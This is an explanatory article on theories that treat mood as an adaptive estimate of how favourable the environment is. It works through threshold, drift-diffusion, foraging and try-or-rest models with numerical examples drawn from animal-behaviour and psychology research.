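# Mood as an adaptive estimate of how favourable the environment is

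## What does it mean to call mood an estimate of the environment?

A mood is an emotional state, such as cheerfulness, gloom or unease, that outlasts the events that caused it and changes how a person or animal responds to later, unrelated ones. Most research on mood concerns its disorders or the brain chemistry behind it, but a smaller group of biologists and psychologists asks what mood is good for. One family of answers treats it as an estimate of how favourable the environment is. On this view, an animal's recent successes, failures and frights carry information about its surroundings, and its mood is a running summary of that information. Mood then affects how hard the animal tries, how much it risks and how readily it flees.

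Mood summarises favourability, meaning how worthwhile effort is in the current surroundings, given their rewards, dangers and demands. A favourability estimate is an internal quantity, built from experience, that represents current favourability and influences many decisions at once.

Rain or sunshine can make fruit more abundant on all the trees in an area at once. As Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) point out in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, an animal that learns about each tree separately, expecting more from a tree after a good visit and less after a bad one, has to discover the same change again at every tree. If instead a few pleasant surprises lift the animal's mood, and a better mood makes it value each further fruit more highly, its expectations will rise faster at every tree it goes on to visit, even though it hasn't worked out that the weather is responsible.

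A sunny morning puts someone in a good mood, and she judges the flat she is viewing more favourably, though the sunshine is no evidence about the flat. Mendl and Paul (2020), in *Animal affect and decision-making*, give the sunny day as an example of an incidental influence on decisions. Carrying her mood over misleads her, whereas it helps the fruit eater because the trees share the same weather.

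Eldar and Niv produced this kind of carry-over in the laboratory. Their participants learned by trial and error which slot machines paid out, then won or lost $7 on a single spin of a wheel of fortune. They then learned about a second set of machines with similar odds. When they later chose between machines from the two sets, the winners preferred those they had played after the win, and the losers preferred those they had played before the loss. Eldar and colleagues report that this pattern appeared in people who described their own emotions as unstable, with 28 in each group. The experiment therefore shows that an irrelevant windfall can affect later learning, but it is a poor guide to how far this happens in people generally.

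### Mood and short-lived emotion

An emotion is a set of changes in thought, motivation and body that a particular kind of situation triggers. Fear, for instance, brings vigilance and readies the body to fight or run. Nettle and Bateson (2012), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood*, distinguish mood from emotion by what they call spillover, meaning that a mood carries over into later activities and other contexts. A person who gets a bad fright has an emotion. If she is still jumpy the next afternoon, in a different place and doing something unrelated, she has an anxious mood. Repeated threats also produce an anxious mood, as an animal gradually develops a more anxious baseline and returns to it even when no threat is present.

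Duration is a rougher guide to whether a state is a mood or an emotion. *Mood As Cumulative Expectation Mismatch* describes moods as typically lasting days or weeks, and emotions as brief, intense reactions. *Relevance of state–behaviour feedbacks for animal welfare* instead treats persistence as a continuous scale, which it illustrates with two imaginary hens. Both begin in a short boredom-like state and look for stimulation. One finds it and recovers. The other keeps failing, and her boredom deepens into a prolonged state resembling depression, with no obvious point at which the emotion became a mood.

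Spillover also has the advantage of being testable. An experimenter can give an animal good or bad experiences in one setting and watch how it behaves in another. In a judgement bias test, the animal meets an ambiguous cue, such as a tone halfway between one that has signalled food and one that has signalled unpleasant noise, and the experimenter records whether it responds as though food were coming.

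### The vocabulary of estimation

An animal needs to estimate only what it cannot observe. For example, it cannot directly observe whether this is a good year for fruit. The kind of year affects what the animal will find at every tree, but no single tree is enough to show which kind it is. *Depression and anxiety* describes a simple case, in which an agent (anything that perceives and acts, whether animal, person or program) meets a series of opportunities in surroundings that may be favourable or unfavourable. It can find out which only by trying, and because luck affects the results, it will sometimes fail in favourable surroundings and succeed in unfavourable ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the same distinction for artificial agents. The full state of the environment determines what happens next, but the agent receives only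 observations and has to infer the rest from its history.

Evidence is any observation that is more likely under one condition than under another, such as a tree full of ripe fruit. The prior is the probability the agent gives to a condition before a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Some made-up numbers help. Let half of all years be good, and let 80% of trees bear fruit in a good year and 20% in a poor one. The animal starts with a prior of 0.5 for a good year. After one fruiting tree its posterior is

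(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

That 0.8 becomes the prior for the next tree, and if that tree is bare, the probability of a good year drops back to 0.5. The agent's belief state is its full set of probabilities, here 0.8 for a good year and 0.2 for a poor one.

A cruder method needs no list of possible conditions. The agent keeps one expectation and adds to it a fraction of each prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. If it expected 10 fruits and found 16, the error is +6. The fraction is called the learning rate. At a rate of 0.25 the expectation rises from 10 to 11.5, while at a rate of 1 it would rise to 16 and earlier trees would no longer affect it.

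Both methods are useful only if the future resembles the present. Autocorrelation is the degree to which conditions now predict conditions later. Nettle and Bateson point out that a kind of food that was too hard to catch today will probably be too hard to catch tomorrow, and that if there were many predators above ground today, there will probably be many tomorrow. If each day's conditions were independent of the others, a mood left over from yesterday would carry no information about today. Volatility is how often or how far the hidden conditions change. A fruiting season may last for weeks, while a shoal of fish can move on within an hour.

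The estimate also takes in the agent's own body, so "estimate of the environment" is slightly misleading. An animal that is lame today is likely to be lame tomorrow, and the same predators are more dangerous to it than to a healthy animal. The harm done by a wasted effort also depends on the animal's reserves, the stored energy (or, for a person, money) that keeps it going when rewards fail.

Researchers who agree that mood is an estimate disagree about what it estimates. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, describe mood as something like a prior, which an animal builds from past rewards and punishments and from its capacity to deal with them. For Eldar and colleagues, mood represents momentum, the direction and speed at which the availability of reward is changing. These two ideas could be told apart by comparing an animal in a rich valley that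 is getting poorer with one in a poor valley that is getting richer, since the first has more reward available but worse momentum. *How mood tunes prediction* discusses a third view, from Clark and colleagues, that moods are expectations about uncertainty. On their account, a person with major depression is certain that the world will be uncertain and volatile. This claim is more about predictability than about how well effort is rewarded, so evidence for it would not necessarily support the view that mood estimates favourability.

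### Two thresholds and the moods they define

In Nettle and Bateson's account, the estimate affects behaviour through response thresholds. A response threshold is how strong the evidence of a reward or threat must be before the agent acts on it. For example, a rustle might be a predator or the wind. An animal with a lower threshold for threat flees from more rustles, which wastes energy but makes it less likely to be killed. Nettle and Bateson give a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common predators are and how harmful it is to flee needlessly or to ignore a real predator.

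Moods can be placed on two axes, one for readiness to respond to possible reward and one for readiness to respond to possible threat. Crossing the axes gives four regions.

| | Slow to respond to threat | Quick to respond to threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick to respond to reward** | Positive mood | Anxious mood |
| **Slow to respond to reward** | Depressed mood | Depressed and anxious mood |

Someone with a low threshold for reward pursues it on slight encouragement, feels optimistic and will try new approaches. Someone with a high threshold loses pleasure in things and feels pessimistic and tired. Nettle and Bateson interpret these three symptoms as parts of one reluctance to pursue rewards, in which the person feels that she won't enjoy the reward, probably won't get it, and doesn't have the energy to try. They call this the depressed end of the axis, without implying any illness. Someone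 with a low threshold for threat is vigilant, sleeps poorly and is ready to drop everything at a hint of danger.

The two thresholds can move separately. A long run without reward should push an animal towards depressed mood, and a run of punishments towards anxious mood. Nettle and Bateson find some support for this in people, in whom loss or humiliation typically precedes depression and danger typically precedes anxiety. Pleasantness runs diagonally across the scheme, from the depressed and anxious corner to the positive one. A rival layout uses that diagonal as its valence axis (how positive or negative a mood is) and has arousal as its other axis. Trimmer, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States*, note that the two layouts differ by a 45-degree rotation, so choosing between them is largely a matter of convenience.

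The axes don't explain why mood is so general. Nettle and Bateson cite an experiment in which adding cover to birds' housing changed how the birds responded to cues of toxins in their prey. Cover affects the danger from predators, and there is no reason to think that places with many predators also have more poisonous prey. A bird would seem to be better served by separate moods for separate dangers. Nettle and Bateson tentatively suggest that an animal's physical condition affects how well it copes with every kind of setback, so a change in condition should shift all its thresholds together. This is a reasonable guess, though it is hard to see how adding cover would do much to a bird's physical condition.

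### Three claims that need different evidence

People who call mood an estimate of the environment may have any of three claims in mind.

The usefulness claim is that an agent that estimates favourability does better, in surroundings of some stated kind, than one that doesn't. Mathematics and simulation can settle this. Nettle and Bateson compare such an agent with an animal whose thresholds return to the same values after every bout of experience. Trimmer and colleagues model an animal that must approach or avoid an unknown creature, which may be predator or prey. The best decision depends on five things: the probability of a predator, the speed of predators, the speed and size of prey, and how much the animal's own life is worth in future offspring. Two numbers, a tendency to approach and a tendency to avoid, summarise all the information about these that the decision requires. In simulations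 with artificial learners, *The pursuit of happiness* found that comparing rewards with prior expectations sped up learning in a wide variety of environments. Such results apply to real environments only so far as they resemble the modelled ones.

The biological claim is that human and animal mood is such an estimate. Testing it requires evidence from living creatures, whose moods must rise and fall with the quantity in the model and must shift their behaviour in unrelated settings in the direction the model predicts. More evidence is needed if the claim is also that natural selection produced mood for this purpose. In *Emotional disorders in evolutionary perspective*, Nesse (1998) requires researchers to describe explicitly the situation in which an emotional state is supposed to help, then show that the state arises in that situation and that its features improve the animal's ability to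 cope. He is sympathetic to the idea that depression promotes disengagement, the withdrawal of effort and commitment from a goal that is not being reached, but he allows that depression may be a disease with no adaptive significance.

Showing that an estimate of the environment would be useful does not show that mood is one, because evolution may have produced the same benefit by other means. *Trust your gut* gives the example of energy reserves. A fat animal has evidently been eating well, so its fat already serves as a memory of recent conditions, and by acting on its reserves it can do almost as well as an ideal Bayesian learner. Moods might work in a similar way, but the calculation cannot show that they do. Moods might also follow something other than reward. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, people's happiness from moment to moment reflected surprises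 that helped them learn how the task worked. The size of their rewards made no difference, although earlier experiments with gambles had found that it did. Trimmer and colleagues say explicitly that they have not tried to show that the brain represents emotion along their two axes.

The training claim is that an artificial agent trained by reward across many environments acquires an estimate of favourability that nobody designed into it. The natural place to test this is meta-reinforcement learning, in which designers train one agent on many different tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new task from experience within it. To establish the claim, a researcher would have to find a quantity inside the trained agent that tracks how favourable the environment is and persists into later, unrelated situations, and then show that altering it changes many of the agent's decisions together. A high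 score would not be enough, because the agent might have learned a separate rule for each task.

Building the estimate into an agent by hand doesn't show that training would produce one. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) describes an agent with a variable called "stress", defined as a normalised measure of recent negative prediction error. If that agent does well, the result may show that the variable is useful. Whether training would have produced such a variable unprompted depends on whether the training environments rewarded having one. Good evidence about starlings or people wouldn't settle that question either, because natural selection and a training algorithm work on different materials and under different pressures.

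### Function and feeling

None of the three claims concerns what a mood feels like. Mendl and Paul organise research on animal emotion using the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's distinction between questions about a behaviour's cause, development, function and evolution. Explaining the function of a mood does not establish what mechanism produces it or whether the animal feels anything.

Nettle and Bateson explicitly set aside felt experience. Because they define mood by thresholds, they can attribute it to many species without implying anything about their consciousness. They grant that the feeling is what matters most to people about mood, but call its origin a hard problem well beyond the scope of their review. Mendl and Paul show the same reservation by writing "mood-like" and "fear-like" when they describe animals. They add that even in humans some affective states may be unconscious, with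 the relevant behaviour but no reported feeling.

A honeybee that treats an ambiguous smell as a sign of something bad after being shaken roughly has shifted its threshold, but that shift is compatible with the bee feeling something or nothing. Mendl, Burman and Paul (2010) state in *An integrative and functional framework for the study of animal emotion* that researchers can measure the neural, behavioural and physiological signs of emotion but cannot assess the experience directly. Fifteen years later, Paul and Mendl still report no reliable access to it. What people conclude about the bee depends mostly on their theory of consciousness. Theories that tie experience to higher, largely cortical processing tend to imply that most animals have nothing like human feeling, while theories that place its origin in older parts of the brain tend to imply that a great many animals have feelings,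 perhaps especially affective ones.

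## When does it pay to carry a mood from one situation to the next?

Fear can help an animal escape a predator without leaving it jumpier the next day, so a capacity for mood needs a further justification. To find one, Nettle and Bateson compare two designs. In one, the thresholds for responding to reward and threat return to fixed values after every event. In the other, each fright makes the animal quicker to respond to the next possible threat, each success makes it quicker to pursue the next possible reward, and these shifts last. Which design does better depends on how well recent events predict the next ones.

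### The best threshold for one decision

Suppose a foraging bird hears a rustle, which may be a predator or the wind. Let p be the probability, before the rustle, that a predator is near. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the rustle is with a predator near than without one. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a predator after the rustle as L × p/(1 − p).

The bird can flee or go on feeding. Fleeing is a true positive (TP) if there is a predator and a false positive (FP), or false alarm, if there isn't. Going on feeding is a false negative (FN), or miss, if there is a predator and a true negative (TN) if there isn't. Write wTP and wTN for what the bird gains from the right choices, and wFP and wFN for what the errors cost it, all as positive numbers. If q is the probability of a predator after the rustle, fleeing is better when

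q·wTP − (1 − q)·wFP > (1 − q)·wTN − q·wFN.

Collecting the terms in q, and putting the odds from Bayes' rule in place of q/(1 − q), gives Nettle and Bateson's rule. The bird should flee when

L > [(1 − p)/p] × [(wTN + wFP)/(wTP + wFN)].

Nettle and Bateson call all four quantities payoffs, but their plus signs are correct only if the error terms are the sizes of losses. So when they set every payoff to 1, they must mean that a right choice gains the bird 1 and an error loses it 1. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, write the same rule with signed payoffs, so each bracket holds the payoff of the right choice minus that of the wrong one. Under their convention, setting all four payoffs to 1 would make both differences zero, and the bird's choice would not matter.

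The threshold falls as predators become more common and as misses become more harmful. A miss may mean death, while a false alarm wastes a few calories. If the cost of a miss is 99, the other payoffs are 1 and p is 0.5, the threshold is 2/100, or 0.02, so the bird should flee even from a rustle that the wind is 50 times more likely than a predator to make. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with a detector that goes off over burnt toast so that it will go off in every real fire. A well-set threshold can therefore produce a lot of needless fear. Nettle and Bateson cite studies in which people unusually unlikely to become anxious had a higher long-term risk of death. This fits the principle, though such people may differ from others in many ways besides their thresholds.

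### What yesterday adds

None of this yet requires a mood, because a bird could be born with the right threshold for the average day. Nettle and Bateson bring in yesterday through two numbers. The first, b, is the autocorrelation of the environment. If the long-run average threat level is m, the expected level today is

m + b × (yesterday's level − m).

The second parameter, d, represents how much yesterday's threats affect the bird's body. A hard day may leave the bird less able to survive a predator it fails to notice, so the model multiplies the harm from missing one by 1 + d × (yesterday's level − m).

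If m = 0.5, every payoff is 1, b = 0.5 and d = 0, then after a day with a threat level of 0.9, the expected level today is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the threshold is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The bird should therefore flee even from some noises that are less than half as likely to occur with a predator nearby as without one. After a day with a threat level of 0.1, the expected level is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

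When d = 1, the bad day raises the loss from a miss to 1.4, which multiplies the threshold by 2/2.4, lowering it to about 0.36. The good day reduces the loss to 0.6, and the threshold rises to about 2.92. The table also gives the threshold when only the body's state carries over from yesterday (b = 0, d = 1).

| Threat level yesterday | b = 0, d = 0 | b = 0.5, d = 0 | b = 0.5, d = 1 | b = 0, d = 1 |
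|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.92 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

Carrying a mood over helps when the evidence of the moment is too weak to settle whether to flee. Suppose noises are either loud or faint, and 60% of predators' noises are loud but only 40% of harmless ones are. With b = 0.5 and d = 0, a bird that resets every night, and so always uses a threshold of 1, flees from loud noises, ignores faint ones and is right 60% of the time. The bird with a mood flees from everything after the bad day and ignores everything after the good one, and is right 70% of the time. If the figures were 80% and 20% instead, both birds would flee from loud noises and ignore faint ones on either day, so the mood would make no difference.

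Something like this carry-over occurs in wild rodents. *Olfactory cues and the value of information* reports that male voles in direct contact with a weasel harvested food 25% more slowly on the second night than on the first. The voles' interpretation of predator smells also changed as they went from having little experience of predators, to being in danger, to gradually forgetting the danger afterwards. Because the voles faced the same kind of danger throughout, this doesn't show that a vole's fright changes its decisions about anything else.

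### Why the benefit might peak in the middle

Nettle and Bateson expect mood to be most valuable when the environment's autocorrelation is intermediate. If it is near zero, yesterday's conditions barely predict today's, so the thresholds should not persist. If it is near one, conditions hardly ever change, so an animal can set its thresholds once and keep them for life. At intermediate values, the animal needs thresholds that last for a while but still change as conditions do.

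In their formula, a higher b always means a larger shift, so the formula alone does not produce this peak. At b = 1, with d = 0, a day at 0.9 would lower the threshold to 0.11. Whether there is a peak depends on which rival the animal with moods is compared with. Its advantage keeps growing with b if the rival returns to the species' average every night, because that rival never adjusts to the place it lives in. If the rival instead learns its surroundings when young and then stops, the advantage shrinks as b approaches one, since there is nothing left to learn. Nettle and Bateson define the alternative to mood as an animal with fixed thresholds, and their argument about high autocorrelation works best if early experience can set those thresholds.

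The formula also assumes that the animal knows yesterday's threat level, but a real animal has to infer whether it is in a good or a bad period from only a handful of encounters.

### When danger lasts, should an animal be bolder?

High autocorrelation may also reverse the direction of the shift. Trimmer and colleagues (2017) point out that the standard rule treats each decision as if it were the only one. In their alternative model, an animal uses one unit of reserves at each step and gains two whenever it forages. It dies if its reserves run out or if it forages while a predator is present, and it needs ten units to breed. As the probability of danger at each step rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the animal should demand *stronger* evidence before it flees.

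An animal should be less ready to flee from a doubtful noise where predators are common and will stay common than where they are rare. When it flees, it misses food that it must collect later under the same danger, so it postpones the risk without reducing it. Where predators are rare, it can make up the meal another time, but where they are always common, it would have to flee too often. Greater danger would still make the animal warier if fleeing didn't reduce its reserves. The same is true if the danger is likely to pass soon, because waiting then makes feeding safer. If the animal also faces a risk of death that it can't control, such as disease, growing danger first makes it warier and then bolder.

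The models differ in their payoffs. Nettle and Bateson's payoffs don't depend on how dangerous the coming days will be, so in their formula autocorrelation only makes yesterday's danger a better guide to today's. In the 2017 model, it also makes hiding less useful. The animal still benefits from carrying over its estimate of danger, since its best threshold depends on that estimate, but a long run of danger should sometimes make it react more calmly to an ambiguous noise. This complicates the idea that repeated threats should produce an anxious mood.

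Some evidence supports the reversal. Trimmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which cichlid fish from a high-risk background responded less intensely to alarm cues than fish from a low-risk one, though they describe the wider evidence as somewhat mixed. McNamara and Trimmer (2019), in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, obtained the reversal even for an animal that uses the same threshold whatever its reserves. But the reversal doesn't always hold. Holen and Sherratt (2021) reviewed models with repeated encounters and found that more danger can make an animal either more or less willing to accept what it meets. For the animal to become more willing, the bad outcome must be bad only relative to the alternatives, as when prey is unprofitable but harmless to eat.

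### Deciding while the evidence comes in

Nettle and Bateson's bird hears one rustle and acts. Real animals can often wait and look again, at the risk that the predator gets closer or the prey gets away. Trimmer and colleagues covered this case in 2013 with the drift diffusion model, a standard account of how people and animals make quick choices between two options. The animal keeps a running tally of the evidence. Signs of prey push the tally up, signs of a predator push it down, and noise makes it wander. The animal approaches if the tally first reaches a boundary above the starting point, and avoids if it first reaches one below. Placing the boundaries further from the starting point makes decisions slower but more accurate.

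The best boundary positions depend on what the animal loses by delaying. Let V be the value of the animal's life, measured in future offspring, c the size of the prey, T the time taken to decide, and k and s the speeds of the prey and the predator.

| | Approach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| **Prey** | V + c·e^(−kT) | V |
| **Predator** | 0 | V·e^(−sT) |

Approaching a predator is fatal. Avoiding one works less well the longer the animal waits, and prey becomes less rewarding in the same way. As predators become more likely, the boundary for avoiding moves closer to the starting point. At some probability it reaches that point, and the animal flees from any newcomer without looking further. When predators are unlikely enough, the animal approaches at once. If other animals move slowly, stopping to look is worthwhile over a wider range of probabilities.

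Mood sets the boundaries before the newcomer appears. Trimmer and colleagues score how close each boundary is from 0 to 1, with x for approaching and y for avoiding. Expectation is then (x − y)/√2, which is positive when the animal leans towards approach. Preparedness is (x + y)/√2, which is high when both boundaries are close. An animal with x = 0.8 and y = 0.6 has the same expectation as one with x = 0.3 and y = 0.1, about 0.14. The first animal's preparedness is 0.99 and the second's is 0.28, so the first will decide much sooner. Expectation corresponds to how pleasant a mood is, and preparedness to how aroused it is.

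Two settings are enough for the best choice because a decision with two boundaries has only two numbers to set, however many facts about the world go into setting them. Trimmer and colleagues accept that the result holds only where the decision reduces to two parameters, and they leave open how to add a third option, such as ignoring the newcomer. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* likewise notes that the classical model, although it derives from the statistically best test for independent choices, leaves out many features of decisions in natural environments. The 2013 model does explain how a bird could store a long history of encounters very compactly and still have the information it needs when the next animal appears.

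The models differ on how an animal's physical condition should affect its mood. In Nettle and Bateson's model, threats that weaken an animal make it flee sooner. In the drift diffusion model, an animal in poor condition has less to lose, so its mood should be more positive.

### Why should predators make a bird careful about its food?

Every calculation so far has concerned one kind of danger, and none explains why adding cover to birds' housing changed how the birds responded to signs of toxins. Nettle and Bateson reply that a bird's physical condition affects how well it copes with either danger. This corresponds to d in their model.

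Their formula gives the size of this effect. Suppose predators yesterday carry no information about toxins today, so that for toxins b = 0 and only d has an effect. With toxic prey at a prevalence of 0.5 and d = 1, the last column of the earlier table applies: a day at 0.9 lowers the toxin threshold from 1 to 0.83, whereas the predator threshold falls to 0.36. At d = 0.1, the smaller value that Nettle and Bateson use, the toxin threshold falls only to 0.98. Even if eating a toxic insect were so harmful that it outweighed every other payoff, d = 1 would lower the threshold by less than 30%. Shared condition can produce some spillover, but only a weak version of mood unless the effect on the body is large.

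The direction of the effect is also doubtful. A bird that is ill or has lost feathers may be less able to survive a poison. But a bird that has spent the day hiding is hungry, so it loses more by refusing a harmless insect, which raises its threshold for treating an insect as toxic. Trimmer and colleagues (2017) make the related point that foragers may have to accept more doubtful food if toxic food is common.

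In *When Is General Wariness Favored in Avoiding Multiple Predator Types?*, Brilot, Bateson, Nettle and colleagues (2012) examined a simpler form of the problem. Their imaginary bird faces cats and hawks, each with a probability of 0.1 and each with its own best escape. The bird loses 1 if it escapes correctly and 10 if it fails to escape. They found that a greater chance of cats should make the bird quicker to take action against hawks if that action also gives some protection against cats, but not otherwise. Contrary to their expectation, this holds however hard it is to tell the two predators apart, because the bird does best to guess which predator is likelier and act on that guess.

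The few relevant experiments roughly fit the idea that animals should carry over experience from one threat to another when the same response works against both. Vervet monkeys must escape leopards and eagles in incompatible ways, and those that had grown used to false alarm calls about one still responded to calls about the other. Chaffinches mob both owls and dogs, and seeing a stuffed specimen of one made them mob the other more strongly. By this reasoning, the birds with cover should have kept their caution about toxins separate, because they avoid poison by refusing suspicious insects and escape hawks by flying into a bush, and neither response helps with the other threat.

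The reply from shared condition is much more convincing when something has clearly happened to the body. Nettle and Bateson cite starlings that became more sensitive to an alarm call when they had no water to bathe in, presumably because feathers in poor condition made escape harder. In people, illness and disability are associated with both anxious and depressed mood. This makes sense if missing a threat, or putting effort into a reward and failing to get it, does more harm to a weakened person, and it may help explain why anxiety and depression so often occur together.

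Timing would help test whether bodily condition explains why cover affects birds' caution about toxins. If it does, their caution should change only as fast as their bodies do, so a bird given cover an hour ago should treat suspicious prey as it did before. If its caution changes at once, something else must explain the effect. Perhaps different kinds of danger rose and fell together where its ancestors lived, as the amount of fruit does on trees that share the same weather, or perhaps one general mood was easier to evolve than a separate one for each danger.

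## How can an agent tell good times from bad, and why might it stay inactive too long?

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov showed that a single number can represent how good the surroundings are when an animal is deciding when to leave a patch of food that is running out, such as a half-stripped berry bush. That number is the best average rate of energy intake the animal can achieve in the surroundings as a whole, including travelling time. To take in energy as fast as possible over the long run, the animal should leave the patch when its intake rate there has fallen to this average. McNamara, Green and Olsson (2006) describe this result, the marginal value theorem, in *Bayes' theorem and its applications in animal behaviour*.

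Suppose a bird gets 10√t berries from t minutes in a bush, and the next bush is 4 minutes away. It does best to stay for 4 minutes. It then has 20 berries from 8 minutes of flying and feeding, an average of 2.5 a minute, which is also the rate the bush is yielding at that moment. If the next bush is 9 minutes away, the bird should stay for 9 minutes, when both rates are about 1.7. If the bushes are 4 minutes apart and the bird comes across a rare one that yields half as much as the others, it should leave after one minute. The bird doesn't need to compare bushes, because its average rate already reflects how rich the others are and how far apart they stand.

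Animals roughly follow the theorem. In *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations*, Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2025) had eight mice run between two ports that gave sugar water at a dwindling rate. The mice stayed longer at ports that ran down slowly, and a little longer when the track was 4 metres long instead of 1. But they generally stayed too long, especially where the sugar water ran down fast. A model of perfect foragers that knew the true rates predicted the length of each visit no better than each mouse's average stay did. A model in which the mice had a stable but mistaken idea of the rates predicted visits better, though it also had more freedom to fit the data.

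*Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* lists humans, monkeys, seals and even plants among the organisms that behave as the theorem predicts. Few people would say that plants have moods, so leaving patches at the right time is weak evidence that an organism has moods.

### The same number and the pace of work

Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, argue that the average reward rate should also determine how fast an animal works. Their imaginary rat chooses both what to do next and how long to take over it. If it takes a time τ, the effort costs it C/τ, where C is larger for more strenuous actions. Taking longer saves effort but uses up time in which the rat could have earned reward at the average rate R, so the time costs it R × τ. The sum of the two costs is smallest when

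τ = √(C/R).

With C = 4 and R = 1, the best time is 2 seconds. If R rises to 4, the best time falls to 1 second. Because the equation takes a square root, the reward rate has to quadruple before the best time halves, although Niv and colleagues describe the two as inversely proportional. The equation is exact when reward depends only on how many times the rat presses a lever. When reward also depends on how long the rat has waited, the relation is more complicated, but a higher average reward rate still means faster work.

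The average reward rate, R, is the same whatever the rat is doing, so a rise in R should speed up everything, including actions that earn no food. This would explain why hungry rats are jumpy. Food is worth more to them, so they lose more with every second away from the lever, and they should even groom faster. R therefore has one of the main features of a mood, in that it affects many unrelated actions together. But it rises with hunger even if the cage contains no more food, so it measures what the surroundings are worth to this animal at the moment. It also depends on the animal's own efforts. While a rat is learning a task, a higher R makes it work faster, which can earn it more food and raise R again.

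Niv and colleagues also propose that the brain represents this average by its background level of dopamine, rather than by the short bursts thought to signal prediction errors. To simulate a loss of dopamine, they cut R by 60%, which lengthens the best time for every action by 58%. Their simulated rats pressed the lever less, most noticeably when each pellet required many presses, and real rats with depleted dopamine do the same. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) casts doubt on this part of the theory. It found that dopamine changed how vigorously healthy volunteers acted, but not through the value of their time. The argument about the best speed doesn't depend on dopamine, so it still holds if this result is right.

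### When the animal doesn't know the average

An animal in a new place has to learn how good its surroundings are. The simplest method is to keep a running average of reward and correct it by a fraction of each prediction error. In the learning model in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, steps spent travelling count as zero reward, so long journeys lower the estimate. The theorem does not specify what period the average should cover. *To Do or Not to Do* suggests that a case could be made for a day, a season or a lifetime, and the answer must depend partly on how fast conditions change.

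A forager can also treat each find or failure as evidence about its environment. This is Bayesian foraging, which John McNamara, Alasdair Houston and others developed from the late 1970s. The forager's prior expectations come from its own past or from natural selection on its ancestors. McNamara and colleagues give the example of a squirrel cracking nuts. Three quarters of the nuts are easy and take 1 minute on average, and the rest are hard and take 5. When the squirrel picks up a nut, it can expect to need 2 minutes. If the nut is still whole after 2 minutes, it can expect to need another 3.5, and after 5 minutes another 4.8, because the longer a nut stays whole, the more likely it is to be a hard one.

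The squirrel only has to learn that a nut it has been trying to open for a while will probably take a good while longer, and it can learn this without knowing that there are two kinds of nut. For this reason, McNamara and colleagues test whether animals behave as a Bayesian would, without assuming that they mentally represent probabilities.

What a forager should conclude from finding food depends on its prior. If every patch holds the same number of items, each find means that fewer are left, which is a reason to leave. If patches vary and the forager can't tell them apart in advance, a find suggests that this patch is rich, which is a reason to stay. According to *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process*, bumblebees adjust their behaviour in this way, but bluegill fish don't. Biologists disagree about how common the ability is. *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation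 in animals* quotes some who are surprised that anyone doubts it and others who call the evidence scant. The question is hard to settle partly because, as *The Glass is Half-Full* points out, a running average often does nearly as well as Bayesian learning, so the two can be hard to tell apart from behaviour. Webb and colleagues found a difference in mice when they made the timing of rewards erratic. The model that best predicted the mice's visits combined a prior with the rewards of the current visit. Its typical error was 3.5 seconds, against 4.0 for the best model without a prior.

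A prior can also make some things impossible to learn. If an animal's prior probability for something is zero, no evidence will raise it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that an animal whose ancestors always lived among predators may never learn that a laboratory is safe.

### An agent that can only try or rest

Many evolutionary explanations treat depression as a way to avoid wasting effort when it brings little reward, but they don't easily explain why low mood so often continues after conditions improve. Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions*, examined whether the difficulty of telling good times from bad could explain this.

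In the model by Trimmer and colleagues, an agent either tries or rests at each step. The reward is 0 for resting, +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A try succeeds with probability 0.8 in good conditions and 0.2 in bad ones, so the average reward for trying is +0.6 in good conditions and −0.6 in bad ones. Conditions switch between good and bad, either slowly or fast. When switching is slow, the probability of a switch is 0.01 per step, and a spell of good or bad conditions lasts 100 steps on average. When switching is fast, the probability is 0.4 and a spell lasts 2.5 steps on average. With probability 0.001 per step, switching changes from slow to fast or from fast to slow. The agent behaves as if it knew all these figures, but it doesn't know whether conditions are good or how fast they are switching. The researchers calculated the best possible rule for when to try.

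Suppose the agent gives good conditions a probability of 0.5, tries, and fails. If the odds are the same as for the fruit trees in good and poor years, the failure lowers the probability to 0.2, as a bare tree would. The agent must also allow for conditions switching before the next step. If switching is slow, the new probability is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206. If switching is fast, it is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. The failure therefore makes good conditions at the next step much less likely in a slowly changing world, but only slightly less likely in a fast-changing one. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so it has to weigh both answers. If it tries again at once and fails again, it should also raise its probability for slow switching from 0.5 to 0.56, because repeated results are more likely when conditions persist.

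Trying can be worthwhile even when failure is more likely than success, because the agent learns from the result. When the probability of good conditions is 0.4, a try loses 0.12 on average. But it has a 44% chance of succeeding, and a success would raise the probability of good conditions to 0.73. If conditions switch slowly, the next try would then gain 0.27 on average. Weighted by the 44% chance of success, that gain is about 0.12, enough to offset the first try's average loss, and more tries will probably follow. If conditions switch quickly, the next try after a success gains only about 0.05 on average, because what the agent has learned soon goes out of date.

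Trimmer and colleagues simulated agents that followed the best rule and recorded how many were resting once the proportions had settled.

| | Slow switching | Fast switching |
|---|---|---|
| **Good conditions** | 9% resting | 32% resting |
| **Bad conditions** | 82% resting | 39% resting |

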